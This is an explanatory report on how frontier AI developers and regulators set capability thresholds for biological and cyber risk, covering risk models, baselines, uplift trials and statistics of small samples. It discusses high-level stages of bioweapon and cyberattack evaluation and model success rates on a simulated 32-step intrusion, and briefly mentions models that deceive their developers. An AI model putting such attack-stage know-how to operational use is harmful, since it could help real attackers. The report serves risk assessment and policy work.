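# Setting dangerous-capability thresholds when evidence of low-level harm is disputed

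## What capability thresholds are and why harm at low levels is hard to establish

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models, set thresholds for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, chiefly helping with biological or chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The developer tests each new model, and one that falls short of the threshold may go ahead with ordinary safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must first add stronger safeguards, such as filters that block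 dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the file of numbers that a thief could copy and run). In the extreme case, the developer holds the model back.

Ability comes in degrees, so someone has to choose the level, or threshold, at which stronger safeguards apply. This is harder because people disagree about whether models below the threshold are harmless. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) thought that existing systems might already be making cybercriminals more productive, but treated help with biological weapons as a danger of future systems. If weaker models do add to the risk, a threshold above them leaves that risk without the stronger safeguards. If they don't, a lower threshold burdens developers and users without making anyone safer.

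### Capability, risk and computing power

Developers and regulators can also set thresholds for quantities other than capability. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk, meaning the probability and severity of harm, that they consider too high. Older industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, according to Koessler and colleagues, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

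A training-compute threshold is a stated number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can forecast a model's training compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it. But training compute is a poor guide to danger and can at most identify models that deserve a closer look. Better algorithms can give a small model harmful abilities, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and some very large models have only benign ones. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts on 98 statements about thresholds in the autumn of 2024. The experts disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but they widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

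People care about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it well for AI. Developers have settled on capability thresholds mainly because capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than computing power is.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. A company would first define how much risk is too much. It would then build a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed that limit.

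Suppose, for illustration, that a company will accept a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance that some group acquires a biological weapon. In its risk model, five groups try each year, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. The company can then accept an AI system that raises each group's chance to at most about 1.02 per cent, so the capability threshold should be the level of ability that gives that much help.

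Even when risk estimates are weak, risk thresholds can help a company treat different dangers consistently. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds by feel may end up tolerating far more risk in one field than in the other. Fixing a limit on risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an awkward estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But Koessler and colleagues concede that the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate people to define the limits.

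Even experienced regulators disagree about how often fatal accidents can acceptably occur. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the tolerated frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. The recommendation also still relies on the weak estimate, although the company makes it when setting the threshold instead of making a new one for each model's release decision. That is a practical gain, but a threshold based on a bad risk model will be wrong for every model tested against it.

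Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that frontier developers usually express acceptable risk through capability thresholds alone. Some developers link their thresholds to harm scenarios, but these mainly capture whether a harm is possible, and often leave out how likely it is and who might try to cause it.

### Who has to set them

Several laws and commitments now call for thresholds, and all of them let the developer choose the level. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, had signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The full text,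 which the AI policy archive AGORA lists as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies to define thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, such as the setting in which the model is used. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep its risk below the threshold.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, as the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signatories must set measurable risk tiers, based on model capabilities, before they assess a model against them, so they cannot change their minds just before a release about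 how much risk is acceptable. They still choose that level themselves, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with revenues above $500 million and models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. The definition gives no figure for how probable such an incident must be.

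New York's law has almost the same wording. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that does not comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A developer in either state therefore has to set a threshold and defend it, even if no one knows what happens below it.

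### The low end of the dose-response curve

Regulators of chemicals and radiation have faced the same difficulty for much longer. They work with a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of exposure to the amount of harm. Researchers can usually measure the curve at high doses, but at low doses they have to assume its shape, and four shapes are in dispute.

The first curve has a true threshold, a dose below which the body repairs or tolerates the exposure and the added harm is zero. The second is a straight line. Harm is proportional to dose at every level, so no dose is free of risk. Radiation scientists call this assumption the linear no-threshold model, or LNT, and still argue over it. On the third curve, which they call supralinear, each unit of dose does more harm at low doses than at high ones. The fourth is hormesis, in which a small dose does some good and harm begins only at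 higher doses.

The choice of curve matters a great deal when many people receive a small dose. Suppose researchers find that 100 units of a substance cause 10 extra cases of disease per 1,000 people, but they cannot measure the effects of smaller doses. All four curves can fit this result, yet they predict different outcomes if a million people receive one unit each. A threshold anywhere above one unit predicts no extra cases, and a straight line predicts 100. A curve that rises with the square root of the dose, which is one example of a curve that is steeper at low doses, predicts 1,000. Hormesis predicts fewer cases than with no exposure at all.

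"Threshold" has two senses here. A true threshold would be a feature of the curve relating capability to harm, though there may not be one. A developer or regulator chooses where to set a capability threshold, and can do so whatever the curve's shape.

Harm from AI could plausibly follow any of the four shapes. If building a weapon takes ten difficult steps and a model helps with nine, an attacker may be just as likely to fail as before, and harm starts only when the model can help with the tenth. If every bit of advice saves a few attackers from a few mistakes, harm grows from the start. The earliest and crudest help might matter most where attackers are numerous and unskilled, as in online fraud. And a modest model could help people who repair software more than people who break into it, in which case harm would fall before rising.

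### Small effects and rare events

Harm at low levels stays in dispute because detecting small effects requires very large studies. Suppose a disease affects 20 in 100 people who have not been exposed. By the usual standards (an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm), a study needs about 25,000 people in each of two groups to detect a rise to 21 in 100. Detecting a rise to 20.1, a tenth of that increase, takes about 2.5 million in each group, a hundred times as many. Unless the researchers assigned the exposure at random, slight differences between the groups in age or smoking can easily produce a gap that small on their own.

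The invented company above is in a worse position. To distinguish a 1 per cent chance of success from a 1.02 per cent chance, an experimenter would have to watch about four million attempts with the AI system and four million without it. No trial with human participants comes close to that size, so the amount of help that would break the company's own risk limit is far too small for it to detect.

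Severe harm is also rare or has never happened, and its absence so far does not prove that the risk is low. If a kind of event has not occurred in a given number of years, its true yearly rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be up to about three divided by that number. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with an average rate of about three per decade. Aviation regulators can work with a figure of one in a billion because, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. For AI the record is short, and new kinds of failure may have no precedent in it. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about malicious actors.

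Researchers try to fill the gap with experimental and observational evidence. Experimental evidence comes from studies in which researchers assign the exposure, such as randomised trials and animal experiments. This lets them attribute a difference between groups to the exposure, but they can rarely make a study large or dangerous enough to show severe harm. Observational evidence comes from data on exposures and harms as they occur in the world, such as epidemiology, incident records and reports of misuse. It covers actual harm to people, but those exposed may differ from everyone else in ways that also affect the outcome.

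The new state laws in California and New York will add some observational evidence, but little about harm at low levels. Both require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition covers only events in which someone has already suffered harm, except for one category covering models that deceive their own developers. A developer therefore doesn't have to report a case in which a novice gets a little help from a model but fails to make a weapon.

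### How far capability resembles a dose

Capability resembles radiation dose in that harm plausibly increases with both, and at low levels any effect is too small to measure. As with radiation, a slight increase in risk per person can matter when many people are exposed, and a model can have millions of users. So a developer, like a radiation regulator, has to assume something about harm at levels too low for it to be measured.

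Capability has no unit comparable to those used for doses of radiation or toxic substances. Radiation protection uses the sievert, and toxicology uses milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Capability is measured with test scores, and a score of 80 does not mean twice as much ability as a score of 40. Rescaling the test can therefore turn a straight line between capability and harm into a curve that is steep or flat at the bottom, with no change in the facts. A true threshold remains after rescaling, and so does a benefit at low levels, but whether harm is proportional to capability can't be answered until someone chooses a unit. The zero point is also unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues found developers measuring added risk against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

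AI capabilities also change while researchers study them, unlike the properties of a chemical such as benzene. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier systems. About a year later, the chairs of the European Code gave o3 and Claude 4 Opus in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A careful study of harm can easily take longer than that, so its results may describe models that most people have stopped using.

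The most fundamental difference from toxins and radiation is that people who adapt cause much of the harm from AI. Attackers look for weak targets and learn from one another how to get more out of the same model, and defenders learn as well. Koessler and colleagues therefore count the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and the preparedness of society, as causes of risk alongside capability. A study of people exposed to radiation in the 1940s can still inform a limit today, because human tissue responds much as it did then. A measurement of what attackers could do with a model last year will not stay useful for nearly as long, even if the model has not changed.

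## Defining the harm, the baseline and the measurable trigger

Before it runs any test, a developer that wants a threshold outsiders can check must specify who might misuse the model, what harm they might do and the unit for counting that harm. It must also choose a baseline, the tools and conditions against which it measures added risk. For example, measuring how much a model helps a novice requires first establishing what the novice could do without it. The developer then needs an indicator, a measurable stand-in for the harm, and a trigger, the result on that indicator at which it must add stronger safeguards.

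Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, worked through these choices using the published thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted a minimum threshold that all three companies could share and an auditor could verify. They set one for cyberattacks, with many reservations, but could not set one for biological weapons.

### The actor, the harm and the unit

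The choice of actor matters because a model that explains textbook methods well might greatly improve a novice's chances but not help a state laboratory at all. Anterola and colleagues sort cyber attackers into five tiers, from unskilled criminals who attack in large numbers to nation states. Their biological tiers range from a novice with basic scientific training to a state weapons programme.

Developers also have to decide how large a harm they mean. The higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as Covid-19. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times the figure in California's SB 53 but far below Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense and leaves the statutory definition to separate compliance documents.

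Anterola and colleagues measure biological harm in casualties and cyber harm in dollars. Dollar figures look more precise than they are. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate includes spending on defence but excludes stolen intellectual property. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. A developer that used the FBI's figure as its total would conclude that AI could add far less harm, even if it agreed with the paper about what AI can do.

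### The companies' current wording

The table gives paraphrased thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological thresholds also cover chemical weapons. A zero-day is a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

| Company and version | Biological, lower level | Biological, higher level | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon | None |
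| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without people | "High": automates entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. "Critical": finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems without people, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
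| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic has revised its policy twice since version 3.2, the one in the July comparison. In May 2026 it rewrote the higher biological threshold. The old wording covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors make weapons far worse than Covid-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded in April that many existing models already met this threshold if it was read literally. The new wording covers a model only if it enables a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic raised the amount of help that counts but lowered the severity of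 harm required, from far beyond Covid-19 to comparable with it.

OpenAI still applies its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the new model Astra was the company's first to meet the framework's Critical cyber threshold. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

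The three companies' lower biological thresholds are similar, since each refers to substantial help for people with modest skills or resources. For cyber, OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow, so a model could meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. "Severe scale" also needs a number before anyone can check it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks and gave each less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. It found many thresholds that rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

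### How the baseline changes the answer

The companies have also picked different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold takes a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic's higher biological threshold takes a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and its lower one has no stated baseline.

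The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team of novices has a 2 per cent chance of completing some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 3 per cent with today's internet but no AI, 6 per cent with rival models that anyone can already use, and 7 per cent with the new model. If the company's trigger is a doubling of the chance, the new model crosses the threshold against either of the first two baselines. Against rival models it raises the chance by only a sixth, so the company can report that the model falls well short.

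Each baseline has practical drawbacks. A fixed-year baseline doesn't change, so a company can't make its model look safer by waiting for competitors to catch up. But no experimenter can give a control group the internet as it was in 2021. And once one model crosses the threshold, almost every stronger model will too, so the comparison no longer separates the latest model from the one before. It is easier to give a control group today's internet without AI, as RAND, an American research institute, did in a 2024 study of attack planning. Rival models are the most realistic baseline for a company about to release a model, but also the least stable, because each release raises the baseline.

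### Judging only the marginal risk

Measuring against rivals means judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other AI systems already pose. The argument for this is that a company controls only its own model, so if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withholding that model prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to development as a whole, arguing that if careful companies pause while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

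Small additions accumulate. If ten successive releases, from whichever companies, each raise attackers' chances of success by a fifth, those chances end up about six times as high. Yet no single release doubled them, and every company could truthfully report that it had added little. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry in this way. Measuring against competitors also requires knowledge that a company seldom has. A rival's model may be just as capable but have filters that stop most attackers, in which case it gives them little and shouldn't count as help they already have. Other companies mostly have to guess how well those filters work.

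Anthropic allows itself to use the marginal argument under certain conditions. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on the argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it did to alert the public. If the argument plays a major part, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if others pose it too.

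Anthropic introduced this approach in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI, an AI governance research centre, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A company can avoid the worst of the problem by using a fixed baseline to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and considering rivals' models only when it decides how to respond. An argument about marginal risk might then justify releasing a dangerous model, but it could not change the finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

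### The expected-harm formula

To connect capability with harm, Anterola and colleagues use a formula that Koessler and colleagues' advice on risk thresholds also points towards. For one route of attack over one year,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the world with the model and the baseline world:

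added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks values with AI, and 0 marks values without it. Summing over all routes gives the total. A model can therefore add harm by drawing in more attackers, making each attempt more likely to succeed, or making each successful attempt more harmful.

The paper's figures for phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, start from 80 million attempts a year without AI. A tenth succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. The paper assumes that a model as able as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, open to the public, would add 16 million attempts, of which 12 per cent succeed, adding $19.2 billion. This calculation keeps the success rate of existing attempts at 10 per cent. If AI raised that rate to 12 per cent as well, the addition would be $35.2 billion, so changing this apparently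 unstated assumption about who benefits nearly doubles the result.

Across ten routes of attack, the paper estimates that public access to such a model would add $67.9 billion a year in harm. It then multiplies this figure to reflect the conditions of release. It estimates that publishing the weights would double the harm, since users could strip out the safeguards, while restricting access to vetted customers would cut it to about $0.3 billion. These multipliers are the paper's own assumptions, and it cites no measurements for them. It also sets the number of attempts, success rates and losses on each route so that the baseline adds up to $500 billion, and it counts no benefit from AI to defenders. The only conclusion it states with confidence is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. That reference point comes from SB 53, where it applies to a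 single incident, whereas most of the paper's total comes from many small crimes.

On these figures, a company that set its capability threshold where added harm reached the $1 billion reference point would have to set it well below the level the paper proposes. About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and other low-skill crime, and the paper still counts that $50 billion for a model that cannot complete any sophisticated attack. If AI also helped defenders enough to cancel three-quarters of the low-skill harm, nearly $13 billion would remain. The paper's answer is that its proposed floor doesn't depend on the dollar figures. The floor marks the point at which models first become able to carry out a whole intrusion, and it would stay there even if the estimates of harm changed.

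### Choosing an indicator

Anterola and colleagues want an indicator to meet three conditions, which they take from earlier work on risk modelling. Current models must not already score near the maximum, other researchers must have replicated the results, and the test must be directly relevant to the harm. They reject Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because models already solve about 93 per cent of it. They prefer a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a company. The range is closer to a real intrusion than any puzzle, but every model starts from the same point of entry and no independent group has yet replicated AISI's results. Success rates on the range also can't be treated as success rates against real companies. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimated probabilities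 for each stage of a comparable attack, they got about 8 per cent for Mythos Preview's level of ability, compared with 60 per cent on the range.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed using perplexity, a much more general indicator, alongside other evaluations to set limits on future systems. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek technology outlet InfoCom that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. Perplexity would be easy to measure on every model, but it is weak evidence of who could do what harm.

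When nobody can trace how a capability would lead to harm, a developer can base the trigger on how fast capabilities improve. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger at which a company's models improve at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. That was 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 points a year, so the model did not meet the trigger.

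### A cyber trigger worked through

Under the cyber floor, a developer must add stronger safeguards once its model completes the entire 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using fixed supporting software and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The developer must announce the number of runs in advance. The cyber floor is the lowest threshold, with higher ones for finding unknown flaws unaided and for breaking into hardened targets.

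The rule has to specify a token budget because models do better when they can use more tokens. AISI researchers found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes a task within 100 million tokens might therefore finish it for an attacker who pays for more.

The results below come from the paper, except for the last column. That column gives the range of true success rates compatible with each count at 95 per cent confidence, using the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard exact calculation for successes out of a fixed number of runs.

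| Model | Date | Average steps of 32 | Full completions | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0 to 22% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
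| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |

A count of three in ten has also been reported for GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues give only two in ten, which they take from OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). In their paper, three in ten is AISI's first result for Mythos Preview, from April, before a later evaluation produced six. Whichever figure is right for GPT-5.5, the model meets the proposed trigger, and two sets of ten runs can easily differ by one.

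### What ten runs can establish

The paper treats Mythos Preview as far ahead of GPT-5.5 on this test. It may be, but if the two models had the same true success rate, a gap at least as wide as six successes to two would still occur about one time in six.

Zero completions are even less informative. Ten failed runs can't establish the success rates below 5 per cent that the paper lists for the three models from late 2025 and early 2026 that never finished. Even on the more lenient one-sided calculation, a model that fails all ten runs could have a true success rate of up to 26 per cent. A model that succeeds a fifth of the time, as GPT-5.5 did, would fail all ten about one time in nine. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, a tester needs 59 runs with no successes.

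The requirement that the lower end of the confidence interval be above zero adds nothing, although it was meant to stop a single noisy result from deciding the matter. If the true rate were zero, the model could never succeed, so one success is enough to meet the requirement, however many runs the developer makes. For one success in ten, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent. A model that finishes once in a hundred attempts has a 10 per cent chance of meeting the requirement in ten runs and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred, so a developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would have reason to announce a small number of runs.

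A rule that a single success can trigger may still be a good one, because a completed attack proves that the model can carry it out, and attackers can try again. Someone who makes 50 attempts with a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. But the rule must then be justified on these grounds, because the confidence interval does not prevent a lucky success from triggering it.

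A developer that does want such protection could require the lower end of the interval to exceed some positive rate. At 5 per cent, a model would need three completions in ten runs to cross the threshold. GPT-5.5 would fall short with two and cross with three, so the outcome would depend on the disputed count. A more cautious developer could reverse the burden of proof with a rule-out test, which aims to show that a model is below a threshold. It would apply the safeguards unless the upper end of the interval fell below 5 per cent. No model in the table passes that test, and no model could after only ten runs, so the developer would need many more.

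### Two models in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability, added safeguards, opened a trusted-access programme and published the results in its system card. Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the range. In AISI's tests it also solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High. It triggered no safeguards under Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold. Up to 2025 Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk whose threshold was still unclear, and in February 2026 it removed the category. The proposed floor would have required both companies to act.

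Anthropic still restricted access to its Mythos models, offering them to partner organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. In October 2026 it merged this programme into a scheme with three tiers of verified users, as described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic tested the tiers on a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, with 50 attempts at multistage cyber operations under each. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with the lowest tier of access, and 34 with the middle tier. How dangerous the model was on this test therefore depended on the user's level of access, which supports the argument for counting release conditions as part of the risk. The test did not measure what someone determined to evade the safeguards could achieve.

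Anthropic had no prior commitment in April, so it chose its restrictions case by case and could relax them without departing from its policy. An outsider could check OpenAI's response against a published definition, and OpenAI would have had to explain any decision not to act.

### Why there is no biological floor

Anterola and colleagues tried to repeat the exercise for biological weapons but got no further than the indicator. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. Most tests cover planning and some of the laboratory knowledge needed for enhancement. Models already score near the maximum on one long-standing set of questions about planning. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, leading models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22. Neither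 result shows whether a novice with a model could obtain, grow and spread a pathogen. Anterola and colleagues found no indicator for delivery.

Historical data could not fill the gap either. Cyber researchers can check an estimate against breach reports and records of known software flaws, and correct it when it is wrong. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success for events that have not happened. Trials that compare people working with and without a model come closest to covering the whole chain, but only Anthropic runs them in that form, and other researchers can't replicate them.

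The paper therefore describes the floor it would set if the data existed. Experts would estimate how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success at each stage, with a range for each estimate, and many computer simulations would combine the ranges. The floor would apply if, in at least a tenth of the simulations, the overall chance of success rose by more than a factor fixed in advance (the paper suggests two). The increase would have to come mainly from acquisition, preparation and delivery, where physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skill still hold attackers back. Nobody has published such estimates for those stages, so the three companies' lower biological thresholds have similar wording but no common measurement behind them.

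## Testing for uplift by experiment

Researchers can't watch real attackers work with and without a model, so they run uplift trials. They recruit people, give some of them an AI model on top of the baseline tools, and compare how well the two groups do at a task an attacker would also face. Two such trials with biology novices appeared in February 2026, with seemingly contradictory results. AI made no detectable difference to whether novices completed the main task in the laboratory trial, but it raised novices' odds of a correct answer about fourfold in the computer-based trial. Both trials used models from mid-2025.

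### How researchers build a trial

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.

A trial measures uplift only for the kind of people who take part. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so the result may not carry over to people who have never studied science, and it doesn't cover trained scientists.

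The researchers then divide participants into groups, or arms. Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to an AI arm and 76 to an internet arm. Both arms could use the ordinary internet. The AI arm could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, so the trial measured what the models could do without those safeguards. In the internet arm, Active Site blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

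Participants always know whether they have AI, and this may affect their confidence and effort. But Active Site had couriers mix samples from both arms, so the staff who judged them didn't know which arm any sample came from.

The task has to resemble weapons work without being dangerous. Active Site set five tasks that use harmless materials and together model reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions or technical teaching. A real attacker would have to find or build such a laboratory, and the trial couldn't measure whether AI helps with that.

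The endpoint is the outcome researchers use to judge success. Active Site's main endpoint was completing three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) within 39 four-hour sessions. Such a demanding endpoint is closer to real harm than a quiz score, but few people reach it, so there are few successes to compare.

With five tasks, several milestones and many possible subgroups, a researcher who looks long enough will find a difference somewhere. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish their main endpoint and analysis before they see the results. Active Site still made two changes after the sessions ended. It cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original threshold, and it replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts. It did both before learning who had been in which arm, so it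 couldn't have chosen the changes to favour either arm.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, and Active Site counted them as failures in the main analysis. Leaving them out would hide part of the effect if having AI makes people more likely to persist or to give up.

### Four completions against five

Four people in the AI arm (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against five in the internet arm (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

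Most of the smaller measures favoured the AI arm. In that arm 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet arm, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI arm also did it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI arm ahead at 21 of them. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell growing was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent. That finding deserves some caution because the researchers tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Four independent tests at the usual significance threshold have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one false positive.

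Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85 per cent probability of at least some benefit. (The upper end matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) The same model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32 times. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the preregistered comparison, but a modest benefit is still the best reading of the trial as a whole.

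### What 153 people can and cannot show

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two success rates, p₀ without AI and p₁ with it, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (a + b)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where a is 1.96 for the usual two-sided test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, and b is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, the first factor would be about 7.85, the bracket 0.176 and the squared difference 0.0044. The trial would need roughly 320 people per arm. Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and needs fewer.

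| True effect of AI on a 6.6 per cent success rate | People per arm, two-sided test | People per arm, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth higher (7.3 per cent) | about 23,000 | about 18,000 |
| Half as high again (9.9 per cent) | about 1,090 | about 860 |
| Doubled (13.2 per cent) | about 320 | about 250 |
| Tripled (19.8 per cent) | about 100 | about 80 |

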